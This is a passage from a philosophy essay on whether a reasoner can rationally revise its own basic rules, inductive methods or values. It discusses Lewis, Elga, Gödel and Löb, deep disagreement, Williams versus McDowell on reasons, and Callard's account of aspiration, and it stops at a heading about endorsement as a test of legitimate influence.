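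One argument is that evidence could not give a reasoner a good reason to give up modus ponens. Suppose a woman believes that if a restaurant's takings fell, its staff worked fewer hours, and that the takings did fall. By modus ponens she infers that the staff worked fewer hours, but according to the payroll they did not. She could doubt the conditional, the record of takings or the payroll. She might also consider doubting modus ponens. But she sees a conflict between her beliefs and the payroll only because she trusts modus ponens. If she stops trusting it, she no longer has a conflict that would justify giving it up.

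Joshua Schechter suggested to Boghossian and Wright that a rule might still discredit itself, like a witness who testifies that he is unreliable. If he is reliable, what he says is true, so he is unreliable, and if he is not reliable, he is unreliable anyway. Boghossian and Wright reply that the first half of this reasoning does not apply to modus ponens, because if the rule is sound, the payroll shows only that one of the woman's other beliefs is false.

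Devitt and Roberts are less sure that a reasoner can never undermine her own basic rules. They suggest that she could rationally replace an old rule with a new one if reasoning with either rule showed that the new one was better. The same condition applies to whole methods of weighing evidence. But they give no example in which it leads anyone to give up universal instantiation or modus ponens, and they do not think people should seriously consider giving up universal instantiation.

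A reasoner might restrict a basic rule instead of dropping it, for example by using modus ponens only when the premises meet some further condition. Boghossian and Wright point out that she would then have a new rule, "whenever the premises meet this condition, draw the conclusion", and would apply it without exception. They conclude that people can adjust these rules but must keep some version of both. A person could still lose the ability to reason by them through illness or injury, but she could not give them up by following an argument to the end.

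## Whether a method of reasoning can recommend its own replacement

The adviser may think that the woman with the savings weighs evidence badly in general and recommend a different method. She then has to use her current method to judge whether to replace it with his.

### Immodest methods

The philosopher David Lewis examined this problem in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). An inductive method, in his sense, is a systematic rule for how strongly to believe each hypothesis on any given evidence. Someone who has such a method can use it to estimate quantities such as a racehorse's speed, by multiplying each possible speed by the probability she gives it and adding up the results. She can estimate the accuracy of inductive methods, including her own, in the same way, but the answer may depend on which method she uses. Lewis compares her to a shopper deciding which consumer magazine to trust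 when each one publishes its own ranking of consumer magazines.

Lewis calls a method *immodest* if its user would estimate that it is at least as accurate as any rival, and *modest* if its user would estimate that some rival is more accurate.

Immodesty is a poor reason to trust a method. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing was reliable, and saw the answer "Yes". But modesty is a good reason to distrust a method, because anyone who trusts a modest method and wants to be accurate should switch to the rival it recommends. If that rival is also modest, they should switch again, and continue until they reach an immodest method, if they ever do. Lewis therefore calls immodesty "a necessary condition for stable trust".

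### Carnap's methods

Lewis applied this test to a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had described in 1952. Suppose a reasoner has seen s things, of which sᵢ belong to kind i, and there are k kinds altogether. Her credence that the next thing will belong to kind i is

(sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ)

The number λ measures her caution. She reasons as if she had also seen λ imaginary things, divided equally among the kinds. Suppose the woman has followed ten new restaurants and three have closed. If λ is 0, her credence that the next one will close is 0.3, the proportion that have closed so far. If λ is 2, it is 4/12, or about 0.33, and if λ is 10, it is 8/20, or 0.4.

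Lewis, like Carnap, measured a method's accuracy by the average squared error of its estimates of how common each kind is. He proved that for each sample, exactly one value of λ gives an immodest method. That value is 0 when the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing, so a woman who used it after seeing one restaurant close would be certain that the next would close too. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable, even though his proof seems to settle which method to use.

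His equations also show how a person could arrive at such a method by following advice she trusted. Suppose a town has 16 restaurants and the woman has not yet seen what becomes of any of them. For someone in her position who uses λ, the equations give the most accurate method as

λ′ = 15λ / (16 + λ)

If she starts with a λ of 2, she estimates that 1.67 would be more accurate. After switching to 1.67, she would prefer 1.42, and further switches would take her closer and closer to 0. At 0 she would be certain, before seeing any of the 16 restaurants, that they would all have the same outcome.

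Lewis kept the requirement of immodesty and preferred to blame the measure of accuracy. Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, replied that Lewis had made a conceptual error. As Lewis (1974) explains in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, Spielman's remedy was to ignore how accurate a method would be in circumstances that the evidence rules out. Lewis had considered a similar change in 1971 and thought it would not help someone with no evidence. But Spielman proved that, with his correction, all of Carnap's methods are immodest on any evidence, and he concluded that the test was useless for choosing among them. If he is right, and the woman uses a λ of 2 while her adviser uses a λ of 10, estimating which method is more accurate will give neither of them a reason to switch.

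### Scoring a credence

A simpler calculation shows why immodesty is so common. Suppose the woman's credence that the head chef will stay another year is 0.7. One way to score a credence is to square its distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Her penalty will be 0.3², or 0.09, if the chef stays, and 0.7², or 0.49, if he leaves. She therefore expects a penalty of

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

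For a credence of 0.6, she expects

0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22

Someone whose credence is p expects a credence of q to incur a penalty of p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The second term is 0 when q equals p and positive otherwise, so she expects her own credence to incur a smaller penalty than any other.

The result depends on the measure. If the penalty were the unsquared distance, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for her own credence and only 0.3 for a credence of 1. A person who trusted this score and wanted to minimise her expected penalty would become certain of anything she thought more likely than not. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, points out that it is not irrational to have credences that are not immodest by this measure.

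An immodest reasoner can still defer to someone with more evidence. The woman's credence that her brother's restaurant will close is 0.2, so by the squared score she expects a penalty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Suppose her adviser reasons as she does but has also read the accounts. On her earlier figures, she thinks his credence is 0.43 with probability 0.42 and 0.03 with probability 0.58, so she expects his penalty to be about 0.12, which is lower than her own. She still expects 0.2 to do better than any other particular number she could name, but she doesn't yet know which number his credence is. Christensen notes that immodesty concerns only how her credence compares with rivals specified explicitly, such as "0.3", and not with "the credence that God would have".

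When the adviser tells her that his credence is 0.43, she can infer that the accounts show a loss and adopt that credence without changing her method.

### A magazine that recommends its rival

Adam Elga turned Lewis's comparison with magazines into an argument about consistency, in a chapter of Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement* (2010). His target was the *conciliatory* view, which holds that anyone who learns that a respected adviser disagrees with her should move at least a little towards the adviser's opinion. Suppose someone holds this view, and an adviser she respects thinks that people should ignore disagreement. By her own view, she should become less confident in the conciliatory view.

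Elga thinks this makes the view incoherent. Suppose the editors of *Consumer Reports* tell readers to buy only toaster X, while those of *Smart Shopper* tell them to buy only toaster Y. If the editors of *Consumer Reports* also tell readers to follow *Smart Shopper*, nobody can follow all the advice in *Consumer Reports*. Elga then gives the same argument for two inductive methods that require incompatible states of belief.

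1. After lightning and then a rainbow, M requires X.
2. After lightning and then a rainbow, N requires Y.
3. After lightning, M requires a person to stop following M and follow N.

A person who follows M and sees lightning and then a rainbow therefore has to adopt both X and Y, which is impossible. Elga concludes that no method can coherently recommend a competitor over itself. He defines a competitor as a method that gives contrary instructions for at least one possible later experience.

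Elga proposes being conciliatory about most subjects but not about disagreement itself. This looks like special pleading, like a magazine rating itself first. He replies that the magazine's editors have no choice, because they cannot present their recommendations as good while claiming that contrary ones are better. The same holds for any *fundamental* method, meaning one that no other method governs or evaluates.

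Lewis and Elga object to a method that favours a rival for different reasons. Lewis argues that a person who wants accuracy cannot go on trusting such a method, though the method itself may be consistent. A λ of 2 gives the woman a single credence for each hypothesis and an estimate that 1.67 would be more accurate. She can accept all of these and keep using 2 without conflict, unless she also aims to use the most accurate method. Elga's objection is that the method gives instructions nobody could carry out together, and his argument does not mention accuracy. Lewis's test also depends on the evidence, so a method may pass it today and fail it tomorrow, whereas Elga counts a method as incoherent if it would recommend a competitor after even one possible experience.

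Littlejohn (2019), in *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?*, adds that when the conciliatory view recommends a rival, the reason is not that the rival has higher expected accuracy. It is therefore unclear how the defect Elga claims to have found relates to immodesty at all.

### Doubting a method while following it

Littlejohn argues that Elga's example does not fit the conciliatory view. A shopper cannot buy only toaster X and also only toaster Y, but the woman can stop believing the conciliatory view and still move her opinions toward those of people who disagree with her. He compares her to a lover in an example by John Austin, who may kiss his mistress without thinking about the common good and still serve it.

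Elga anticipated this reply. He holds that when a person becomes more confident in a rival view of disagreement, the way she responds to later disagreements should shift towards that view too. Littlejohn objects that a person can doubt a sound method for bad reasons, and that she should still follow it when she does. Elga therefore needs a case in which she *ought* to believe that she should follow the rival view. But if what she ought to do always matches what she ought to believe she should do, such a case is possible only if the conciliatory view is already wrong, which is what Elga was trying to prove.

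Christensen describes a student, Modini, who lowers her confidence whenever she has evidence that her thinking is unreliable. Some older students, who she has good reason to think are better judges of such questions, tell her that rational people rely on their own minds and ignore this kind of evidence. She concludes that they are probably right and that her own beliefs are therefore probably irrational. But she keeps reasoning as before because she expects to make more mistakes otherwise. Her method can therefore still be immodest in Lewis's sense.

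Christensen thinks it is too narrow an explanation to say that keeping a method one thinks irrational is rational as long as one expects it to be accurate. Suppose another student lowers his credence in a disputed claim from 0.95 to 0.75 when he finds that experts disagree. The older students then persuade him to measure inaccuracy by the plain distance between a credence and the truth. He now expects a credence of 0.95 to be more accurate than his own, with an expected inaccuracy of 0.275 rather than 0.375. Christensen still sees nothing wrong with the student's credence of 0.75, because the student has responded properly to the disagreement.

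Christensen focuses on why the person thinks her belief is irrational. She has a reason to doubt her answer if she learns that a lack of oxygen is impairing her arithmetic, but not if she learns only that her belief isn't self-reliant enough for someone's theory of rationality. This seems right, but it means that an adviser could change her whole theory of good reasoning without changing how she reasons. She would then be somewhat like Harry, who accepted a rule of inference but could not use it.

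Two other replies keep the link between a person's view of a method and her use of it. Bradley (2019) argues in *Are There Indefeasible Epistemic Rules?* that evidence can defeat any rule for forming beliefs, including the rule about disagreement. He accepts that no simple set of rules would then be complete. Littlejohn (2014) discusses Jonathan Matheson's proposal that when instructions conflict, a person should follow the "upstream" one, the one about which method to use. On this proposal, the shopper buys toaster Y.

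Matheson's proposal removes the contradiction, but it also changes what M is. If the instruction to switch always comes first, M requires a person to follow one set of rules until she sees lightning and N's rules from then on, so it never required X after lightning and a rainbow. Similarly, a government that amends its country's constitution by following the constitution's own amendment procedure is still obeying the constitution.

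### Theories that cannot prove their own consistency

Mathematics has a precise version of the question whether a method can support itself. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, and a sentence of arithmetic, written Con(PA), expresses the claim that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA). The same holds for any consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. Even if PA did prove Con(PA), the proof would give no reason to trust PA, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the sentence that it is consistent.

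Most mathematicians who accept PA also believe that it is consistent. They can argue that its axioms are true and the rules of logic lead only from truths to truths, so PA proves only truths and therefore no contradictions. Many philosophers therefore hold the *implicit commitment thesis*, that anyone who accepts a theory such as PA is committed to further claims that the theory cannot prove, including its consistency. A *reflection principle* is a stronger claim of this kind, that for each sentence, if PA proves it, then it is true. (Van Fraassen's reflection principle, about future credences, is different.) Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA can prove this conditional for a given sentence only if it can prove the sentence itself.

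Someone who adds Con(PA) to PA gets a stronger theory, but it cannot prove its own consistency either. In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens if she keeps going:

PA₀ = PA

PAₙ₊₁ = PAₙ + Con(PAₙ)

Stage ω comes after all the finite stages and combines them. Stage ω + 1 adds the statement that stage ω is consistent, and so on. Turing considered statements that every number has some property, where a computer can check the property for any given number. He proved that every true statement of this sort has a proof at stage ω + 1, if one describes the stages in a suitable way. In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that the stages yield every truth of arithmetic if a stronger reflection principle replaces consistency.

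These results do not show that a reasoner could learn any arithmetical truth by repeatedly trusting what she already accepts. In his proof, Turing described the stages so that the resulting theory would be inconsistent if the statement to be proved were false. Anyone who accepts that stage ω is consistent under that description can therefore deduce the statement, but she has no reason to accept its consistency unless she already has reason to believe the statement. Feferman's progression has a similar limitation, because the reasoner cannot tell from the axioms which descriptions to trust.

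The philosopher Walter Dean doubts that accepting a theory always brings the further commitment, because some people's reason for accepting certain axioms doesn't extend beyond those axioms. A finitist, for example, rejects reasoning that treats the infinitely many numbers as a completed whole. On one well-known account, she accepts only primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy proved in 1968 that adding Feferman's stronger reflection principle to this theory yields all of PA. If accepting the weaker theory committed her to the principle, it would commit her to reasoning she rejects. So whether a person's acceptance of a theory supports a stronger one seems to depend on why she accepts it.

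Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described a related obstacle in 2013 for AI systems that rewrite themselves. Such a system might be required to prove that a successor's proofs are trustworthy before building it. In the simplest designs with this requirement, Löb's theorem prevents the system from approving a successor whose proof system is as strong as its own.

### When the old policy can endorse the new one

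The woman used to judge a business by its best year, and her adviser wants her to judge by the average. Suppose he shows her old records of 20 restaurants, and she uses each rule to predict which of them survived. The best-year rule is right about 11 and the average-year rule about 16. She already thinks that better predictions make a better rule, so she can endorse the change by her existing standards. The best-year rule was never fundamental in Elga's sense, because she had other ways of evaluating it. She should still ask how the adviser chose the 20 restaurants.

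A mathematician who adds Con(PA) to PA as an axiom may be in a similar position. PA does not prove Con(PA), but her reasons for accepting PA may support it. Those reasons are part of her policy even though they are not axioms.

Her whole policy is harder to replace in this way, because it includes her dispositions to change how she reasons. If seeing those records would always have led the woman to switch to averages, the switch was part of her policy from the start. So when a consistent reasoner endorses a change of method, she is still following the same policy in new circumstances. But real people are often inconsistent. The woman might be disposed both to trust her adviser's method and to reject its results. She would then have a reason to change something, but Elga's argument would not determine what.

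A change that the old policy supports can still be for the worse. The woman who began with a λ of 2 made only switches that her current method supported, and they led her towards certainty about 16 restaurants she had never seen.

With enough evidence, people may agree without switching policies. If the woman uses a λ of 2 and her adviser a λ of 10, then after a thousand restaurants, of which 300 have closed, their credences that the next will close are 0.300 and 0.302. But someone with an infinite λ would stay at 0.5 however many restaurants she saw, because she treats whether each one closes as an independent toss of a fair coin. She would also expect 0.5 to be the most accurate credence by the squared score, so her adviser could not persuade her to change by citing the records or her own estimates of accuracy.

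## Changes of outlook that prior reasons do not explain

The woman with the savings had a reason to start judging businesses by their average year, because she already wanted better predictions. But after an evening in her brother's kitchen, she cared less about the return on her money, and nothing she had valued before seems to support that change in her values. Under the argument that nothing new can get through, such cases are non-rational influence, in which something causes a change without being a reason for it.

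The philosopher Agnes Callard discusses a simpler example in her book *Aspiration*, a student in a music class. Katsafanas (2019) calls her Jane in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*. At the start of term, Jane does not care for classical music. She has to force herself through symphonies, and promises herself chocolate if she listens a little longer. Suppose that two years later she plans her week around concerts. She can now explain why she listens by pointing to things in the music that did not interest her when she enrolled.

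### Causes that are not reasons

Donald Davidson discussed such changes in "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). When a man exercises because he wants to be healthy and thinks exercise will help, his desire and belief cause him to exercise and are also his reasons for exercising. In the irrational cases that interest Davidson, one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. For example, a young man's wish for a well-shaped calf makes him believe that he has one. The belief pleases him, so he has a reason to want to hold it, but his wish is not evidence that the belief is true.

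One person's wish can cause a change in another person without being that person's reason for it, and neither of them need be irrational. Davidson imagines growing a beautiful flower because he wants someone to enter his garden. The visitor longs to see the flower and goes in. Davidson's wish caused the longing, but the visitor's reason was the flower. Jane's teacher may likewise choose a piece because it usually wins students over. Its usual effect on students is not a reason for Jane to like it, though she may find one when she hears it.

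Davidson thinks this can happen within a single person only if the mind has partly independent parts, so that one can act on another somewhat as one person acts on another. He finds the same structure when a person disapproves of one of her desires and sets out to change it. Her reasons come from her other values, so Davidson concludes that they are not reasons for the new desire. Yet he says that people admire such self-criticism, and that some have thought it the essence of rationality.

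Suppose Jane takes the class because her grandmother has nobody to go to concerts with. She then has a good reason to become a music lover. But her grandmother's loneliness is not a reason to love a Schubert quartet, just as the young man's wish is not evidence about his calf. If the class leads Jane to love the quartet, her earlier values will have caused that love without justifying it. She could still endorse the change beforehand, since she planned it. A person can therefore fully approve of a non-rational influence that changes her.

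This makes Jane look uncomfortably like the young man, and Davidson's essay ends without a test for telling admirable reform from irrationality. Part of the difference may be that a belief about a calf is supposed to match the calf, while a liking need not match anything. But valuing music involves more than liking it. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler in dividing valuing into four parts: a person who values music believes that it is good, responds to it emotionally, sees it as giving her reasons to act, and regards all of this as warranted. Jane's concern for her grandmother could produce the new feelings without any fault of hers. But if it also made her believe that the quartet was a great work, she would be making the young man's mistake, because she has to hear something in the quartet to be justified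 in believing that.

### Disagreement without shared standards

Jane's teacher might try to argue her into changing her outlook. Suppose Jane judges music by how many people enjoy it, while her teacher thinks popularity has nothing to do with merit. They could agree about every note in two pieces and about how many people enjoyed each, and still disagree about which was better.

Ludwig Wittgenstein considered a more extreme case in *On Certainty*, a set of late notes. He imagined meeting people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. If we call them wrong, we are judging them by our own way of settling questions. He wrote that he would give them reasons, but he doubted how far these would go, and added that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion". His example was missionaries converting natives.

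Fogelin (1985), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, developed these remarks into an argument. He begins with two people disagreeing about the order of their errands. One wants to pick up the fish last, and the other wants to go to the supermarket last so that the ice cream doesn't melt. They can argue because they agree about much that neither mentions, including the layout of the town and the fact that ice cream is better frozen. They also agree about how to settle disputes. Someone who doubts how many triples a baseball player hit can look it up in the record book. Even calling a person pig-headed assumes common ground, because it accuses him of resisting reasons he would accept if he had no stake in the matter.

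For Fogelin, a *deep disagreement* comes from a clash between principles that normally lie in this background. Two people may agree about when a fetus's heart starts to beat, and about the sanctity of human life, but disagree about whether a fetus is a person. Or they may agree about the history of racial prejudice but disagree about affirmative action quotas, because one thinks that only individuals have moral claims and the other thinks that groups have them too. Stating these principles openly doesn't settle the matter, since each belongs to a system of beliefs and practices that support one another. Fogelin concludes that argument in such cases is impossible, not just inconclusive, because arguing means appealing to something the other person accepts, and the two sides share nothing that would help.

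If Fogelin is right, a teacher who keeps to the filter cannot argue Jane out of judging music by its popularity. The facts she would accept do not bear on whether to judge music that way, and anything that did change her mind would be some kind of persuasion other than argument.

Andrew Lugg (1986) replied in *Deep Disagreement and Informal logic* that there was no cause for alarm, because people can build common ground by talking to each other. The teacher might ask Jane to compare two of her favourite songs that are equally popular. If Jane thinks one is better, she already uses some standard besides popularity, which they can discuss. Fogelin could answer that their disagreement was never deep. But Adams (2005) asks in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep* how the people involved could know that. Neither the teacher nor Jane could have known before the teacher asked about the songs. Often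 the only way to find out is to keep arguing, so the possibility that a disagreement is deep is a poor reason to stop.

Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argues that people can resolve even deep disagreements rationally, and that they may do so by suspending judgement. If Jane finds that thoughtful people reject her standard and she cannot say why they are wrong, she may reasonably stop being sure of it. She can endorse that change by the standards she already has. But if her teacher suspends judgement too, their disagreement will end without Jane coming any closer to hearing what her teacher hears. Henderson (2020) notes that one can also read Fogelin as mainly concerned with the role of common ground in argument, and on that reading suspending judgement does little to answer him. Jane also has to decide how to spend her evenings, and she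 cannot put that decision off for long.

Larry Wright separates Fogelin's modest claim, that argument cannot resolve some disputes, from his more radical claim that no rational means can resolve them. The distinction matters for Jane because her teacher can play her more music, which is neither an argument nor brainwashing.

Barris (2018), in *Deep Disagreement and the Virtues of Argumentative and Epistemic Incapacity*, goes further than Fogelin and holds that each side in a deep disagreement literally cannot make sense of the other. But he argues that this failure of sense partly cancels itself, which opens new ways for the two sides to understand each other and resolve the matter rationally. Davidson gives a reason to doubt that anyone's whole outlook could be unintelligible to another person. He argues that we cannot say someone thinks a piece of ice is melting unless we also credit her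 with many true beliefs about ice, water and cold. We can therefore recognise a disagreement only against a large background of agreement, though the shared beliefs may not help with the point in dispute.

A trusted critic may change a person's outlook when a stranger could not. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, discusses a proposal to this effect by Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji. They think that nobody can argue against the norms she is committed to, but that she can hear a trusted critic's objections as though they were her own. This may unsettle her view enough for a new one to form. Millgram is somewhat sympathetic but doubts that views are so hard to dislodge from within. Friedrich Nietzsche thought that values tend to overcome themselves, and that thorough training in intellectual honesty, for example, may lead a person to question the value of honesty.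 In Millgram's experience, most people's views, including his own, fail under close questioning, and people often keep them only by refusing to examine them. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, for example, Euthyphro responds to Socrates' questioning by saying that he is late for an appointment.

Millgram recommends that a person whose views all fit together comfortably treat this as a signal to try out a critic's views as her own. Jane could adopt this habit for reasons she already has, if she knows she has been wrong before when her views fit together comfortably. She would then endorse the experiment without endorsing in advance whatever she comes to think.

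### What already moves a person

A further question is whether Jane had any reason to take up music before she cared about it. Bernard Williams argued in *Internal and external reasons* (1979) that a person has a reason to do something only if she could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from what already motivates her. He called this starting point her *subjective motivational set*, or S, which includes her desires, loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways.

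Williams also understood deliberation broadly, to include working out how to combine several aims, imagining an outcome so vividly that a desire appears or disappears, and correcting mistakes. If a man wants a gin and tonic but mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, he has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic, although he thinks he does.

Williams's main argument is about how reasons explain actions. If something is a reason for Jane to take the class, she must be able to take the class for that reason, and it would then explain why she took it. It can do so only if it connects with something that moves her. Suppose someone claims that she has an *external* reason, one with no connection to S. To act on it, she would have to acquire a new motive by deliberating correctly. But she can deliberate only from her present motives. If sound deliberation leads from them to the new motive, the reason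 was already internal.

Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James, whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams allows that people can criticise someone like this, for example by calling him selfish or inconsiderate. But if sound reasoning from Owen's motives could not lead him to decide to join the army, they are wrong to say that he has a reason to join.

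This view resembles the reach premise, that whatever a recipient could accept already lies in Cl(K), her reach, because in both, what a person starts with sets a limit. But Williams limits what counts as a reason for Jane. He can grant that a rousing speech or a year of concerts might give her motives she could never have reached by deliberating. He denies only that she would be responding to a reason she already had. His deliberative routes also extend beyond Cl(K), because they use facts the person doesn't know, such as what is in the bottle.

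These routes have no sharp boundary either. Suppose imagining a concert gives Jane a desire to hear live music, and this desire gives her a reason to learn to read a score. Both steps may be sound. Whether she already had that reason before she imagined the concert depends on whether two sound steps always make a sound route. Nair's work on chains of reasoning suggests that we should not assume they do.

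If Jane admires people who love music, or enjoys difficult subjects, Williams can say that she has a reason to take the class, and she can endorse at least the attempt to change. If nothing in S, her existing set of motivations, supports taking the class, he must say that she has no reason to take it, however much she would gain.

### Coming to see matters aright

John McDowell rejected Williams's inference that a person who comes to think about a matter correctly must do so by deliberating from her present motives. In a 1995 paper, he suggested that she might come to see it correctly through a good upbringing, or later through something like conversion. On this view, she already had the reason before the change, even if no argument from her existing motives would have led her to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Williams defines a person's reasons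 by what she would want if she deliberated faultlessly from her existing motives, while McDowell defines them by what she would want if she were ideally virtuous.

This view fits McDowell's account of virtue. He describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what a situation requires, and compares it to a perceptual capacity. A kind person knows what it is like to face a demand for kindness, even if she never uses the word. Someone who lacks the sensitivity may have no premises from which to work out what she is missing. Similarly, Jane may have enrolled only for the credit, but one evening the slow movement of a quartet held her attention and she began to hear why people cared about it. McDowell could say that she always had a reason to listen but only then became able to recognise it.

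Wang Huaping (2024), in *外在理由与伦理生活* ("External Reasons and Ethical Life"), defends external reasons by treating conversion as a different psychological mechanism from deliberation. He argues that after a conversion, a person's belief that she has a reason can by itself move her to act. If he is right, external reasons can also explain what someone does, so Williams's demand for an explanation no longer counts against them.

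The earlier Jane could not have endorsed this change, because she did not yet have the sensitivity to see its value. The later Jane will approve of it, but most converts approve of their conversion, and a new member of a cult also reports that she now sees clearly. McDowell can reply that one of them is right and the other is wrong. He may be correct, but a person deciding whether to open herself to such a change cannot use his reply to tell which of the two she will be like.

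*The Nature and Rationality of Conversion* describes conversion as a change in a person's way of thinking and holds that its justification depends partly on how it happens. Suppose a pill would make Jane love whatever she heard next, even the hum of a refrigerator. Listening to the quartet is a better way to change because it probably would not have made her love the music if the quartet had been dull. Margolis and Laurence relied on a similar point when they said that seeing a black swan can teach someone a concept while a blow to the head cannot. But the test is incomplete, because a skilful recruiter may also respond closely to what people want, and offer a lonely person real company.

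### Choosing what one cannot yet value

Jane might try to decide by estimating how much she would gain. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that this is impossible for some choices. Paul calls an experience transformative if people cannot know what it is like until they have it and it also changes what they care about most. Her main example is having a first child. To choose in the usual way, a woman would multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, but she cannot assign a value to being a parent because she does not know what it would be like. A music class is a milder case, but Jane also cannot say what loving a quartet would be worth.

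Even if she could supply the figures, she might not know which ones to use. Suppose she has time for one hobby. By her present values, a year of climbing is worth 10 and a year of concerts is worth 2. After the class she would still value climbing at 10 but concerts at 14, and would give up climbing for them. Taking the class therefore leaves her 8 a year worse off by her present values and 4 a year better off by her later ones. The theorem that free information never has negative expected value does not help, because it rests on the assumption that what she wants will not change before she acts on the information.

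Callard reports Edna Ullmann-Margalit's view that a person deciding whether to marry, or whether to leave her country, has to choose between two personalities with different standards of rationality, and that any decision would arbitrarily favour one of them. Ullmann-Margalit did not call such choices irrational, because she doubted that there was a rational way to make them.

Paul suggested that a person could choose rationally out of a desire to acquire new preferences, whatever they turned out to be. The earlier Jane could then endorse taking the class to discover how it would change her. Callard objects that this reason applies too widely, since it is equally a reason to have a child and to emigrate. It would also give Jane as much reason to join a cult as to take the class, but she wants to know whether to open herself to this particular change.

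She could ask former students. If 80 out of 100 say they are glad they took the class, she has ordinary evidence that she will be glad too, though the class may have given them the values they are judging by.

Some people may also have a reason to resist this sort of change. In *An Ethics of Philosophical Belief*, Ranalli describes Sarah, who reads a philosophy paper arguing that love does not exist. She can't find a flaw in it and stops believing that her partner Clara loves her. A few days later she reads a reply and regains the belief. Ranalli thinks Clara could rightly feel wronged, because Sarah let theoretical arguments decide the matter twice. Revising such a conviction changes who a person is as well as what she thinks, so Ranalli holds that people may sometimes set aside theoretical arguments against it, even if doing so is somewhat less rational.

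Ranalli's permission is narrow. It does not cover ordinary evidence, such as Clara's statement that she no longer loves Sarah. It also does not protect racist beliefs, because Ranalli thinks holding them is bad enough to outweigh what the believer would lose by giving them up. But a racist does not think his beliefs are bad, so he would probably think he had the permission too. This makes the permission more useful for judging other people than for deciding when to stop listening.

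### Acting on a reason one knows to be inadequate

Callard thinks that Paul and Ullmann-Margalit overlook a way of acquiring values that is rational throughout. She contrasts two changes in her own life. In one, she was a vegetarian visiting relatives in Hungary and kept refusing the meat they had cooked. She came to think that a good guest would eat it and even enjoy it, so she set about changing her tastes. She knew what to change because she already valued hospitality. Callard calls this *self-cultivation*.

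When she began a doctorate in classics in her early twenties, the only reason she could have given was that she hoped for something like a fulfilling life. She memorised dates, wrote Greek prose in the style of Plato and went to Rome to speak Latin. She came to see the value of this work gradually, as she did it. She calls this *aspiration*, and distinguishes it from trying something to see if one likes it, because she was working to come to like it.

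The Jane who wants to please her grandmother is cultivating herself. Callard's own music student is an aspirant, who suspects that music has a value she can't yet appreciate and wants to learn to appreciate it. In the book, Callard compares her with a student who wants only a good grade, whom Katsafanas calls Brad. Both listen to the symphony their teacher has assigned, but the aspirant would refuse a method that got her the grade without teaching her why music matters. She can't truthfully say that she is listening for the music's sake, because she doesn't love music yet, but if she said that she was listening for the grade, she would sound like Brad.

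Callard answers that Jane acts on a *proleptic* reason, one that anticipates a value she does not yet fully grasp. It has two "faces", one that appeals to the person she is now, who likes good grades and chocolate, and one that reflects the person she is trying to become. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) argues that such reasons are not internal in Williams's sense, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values one already has.

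On this account, the earlier Jane can endorse letting the music correct her standards while admitting that she is a poor judge of the change. Her endorsement is less definite than that of a self-cultivator, who knows what she stands to gain, but more definite than a general wish for new preferences. If the class taught her only composers' dates, she could tell that it was not giving her what she came for.

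Katsafanas agrees that people do this but doubts it requires a special kind of reason. He once hated running. He liked being outdoors, having a clear mind and facing a challenge, so he kept at it and deliberately tried to enjoy it. Running became easier, and he noticed pleasures he had missed, such as holding himself to a course despite the pain. He had enough reason to run at every stage, and he gained more reasons as he went on.

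He also denies that a reason with two aspects is unusual. A good athlete wants opponents who might beat him, and he also wants to win. Neither desire alone explains whom he chooses to play, since he could satisfy the first by tying his shoes together and the second by playing against children. It also doesn't matter that Jane cannot say exactly what she wants, because people seldom fully understand their own goals. She can say that music seems valuable to her, or that people she respects love it and she wants to know why.

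These objections make it doubtful that aspiration needs its own kind of reason, and if Katsafanas is right, Williams can accommodate many aspirants. Jane's respect for music lovers is already part of S, and it leads her to take the class. But it does not supply her later reasons for listening. Katsafanas could not have cited the pleasure of holding his course as a reason for his first run, because he discovered that pleasure only by running. Both gained new reasons, although each step they took made sense to them.

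Callard's view also affects how a teacher should treat a student. In what she calls the parental model, the teacher decides what is good for the student, who need not understand why. In the consumer model, the student already knows what she wants and the teacher supplies it. Callard rejects both for university education, since the first is disrespectful to an adult and the second assumes that students already have the values they come to learn. An aspirant needs help to see what there is to want, but she has to do the work of seeing it herself. The best teacher Callard ever had would listen intently to what she said and then reply, "Another sentence." Callard would panic, sure that she had nothing to add, and then find more to say.

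Callard assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better. A boy who admires an older cousin in a gang may dimly sense that the loyalty among its members is worth having, copy them, and work at caring about what they care about. At first he does this partly for the money and partly for the sake of the person he hopes to become. He can endorse every step, and if proleptic reasons exist, he seems to be acting on one.

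## Endorsement as a test of legitimate influence

The boy who copies his cousin in the gang approves of every step he takes, and Jane, the music student, approves of how she has changed. Yet most people would call the gang a bad influence and Jane's teacher a good one. If a person's approval can distinguish legitimate influence from manipulation, it must matter when she gives it and what she knows at the time.

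*Prior endorsement* means she approves of a change beforehand, judging by the policy she has then. *Concurrent endorsement* means she approves of each step as it happens. *Retrospective endorsement* means she approves afterwards, judging by whatever policy the change left her with. At any of these times her endorsement may also be *informed*, meaning she knows how the other person produced the change and what he wanted from it.

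### Documents, a pill and a music class

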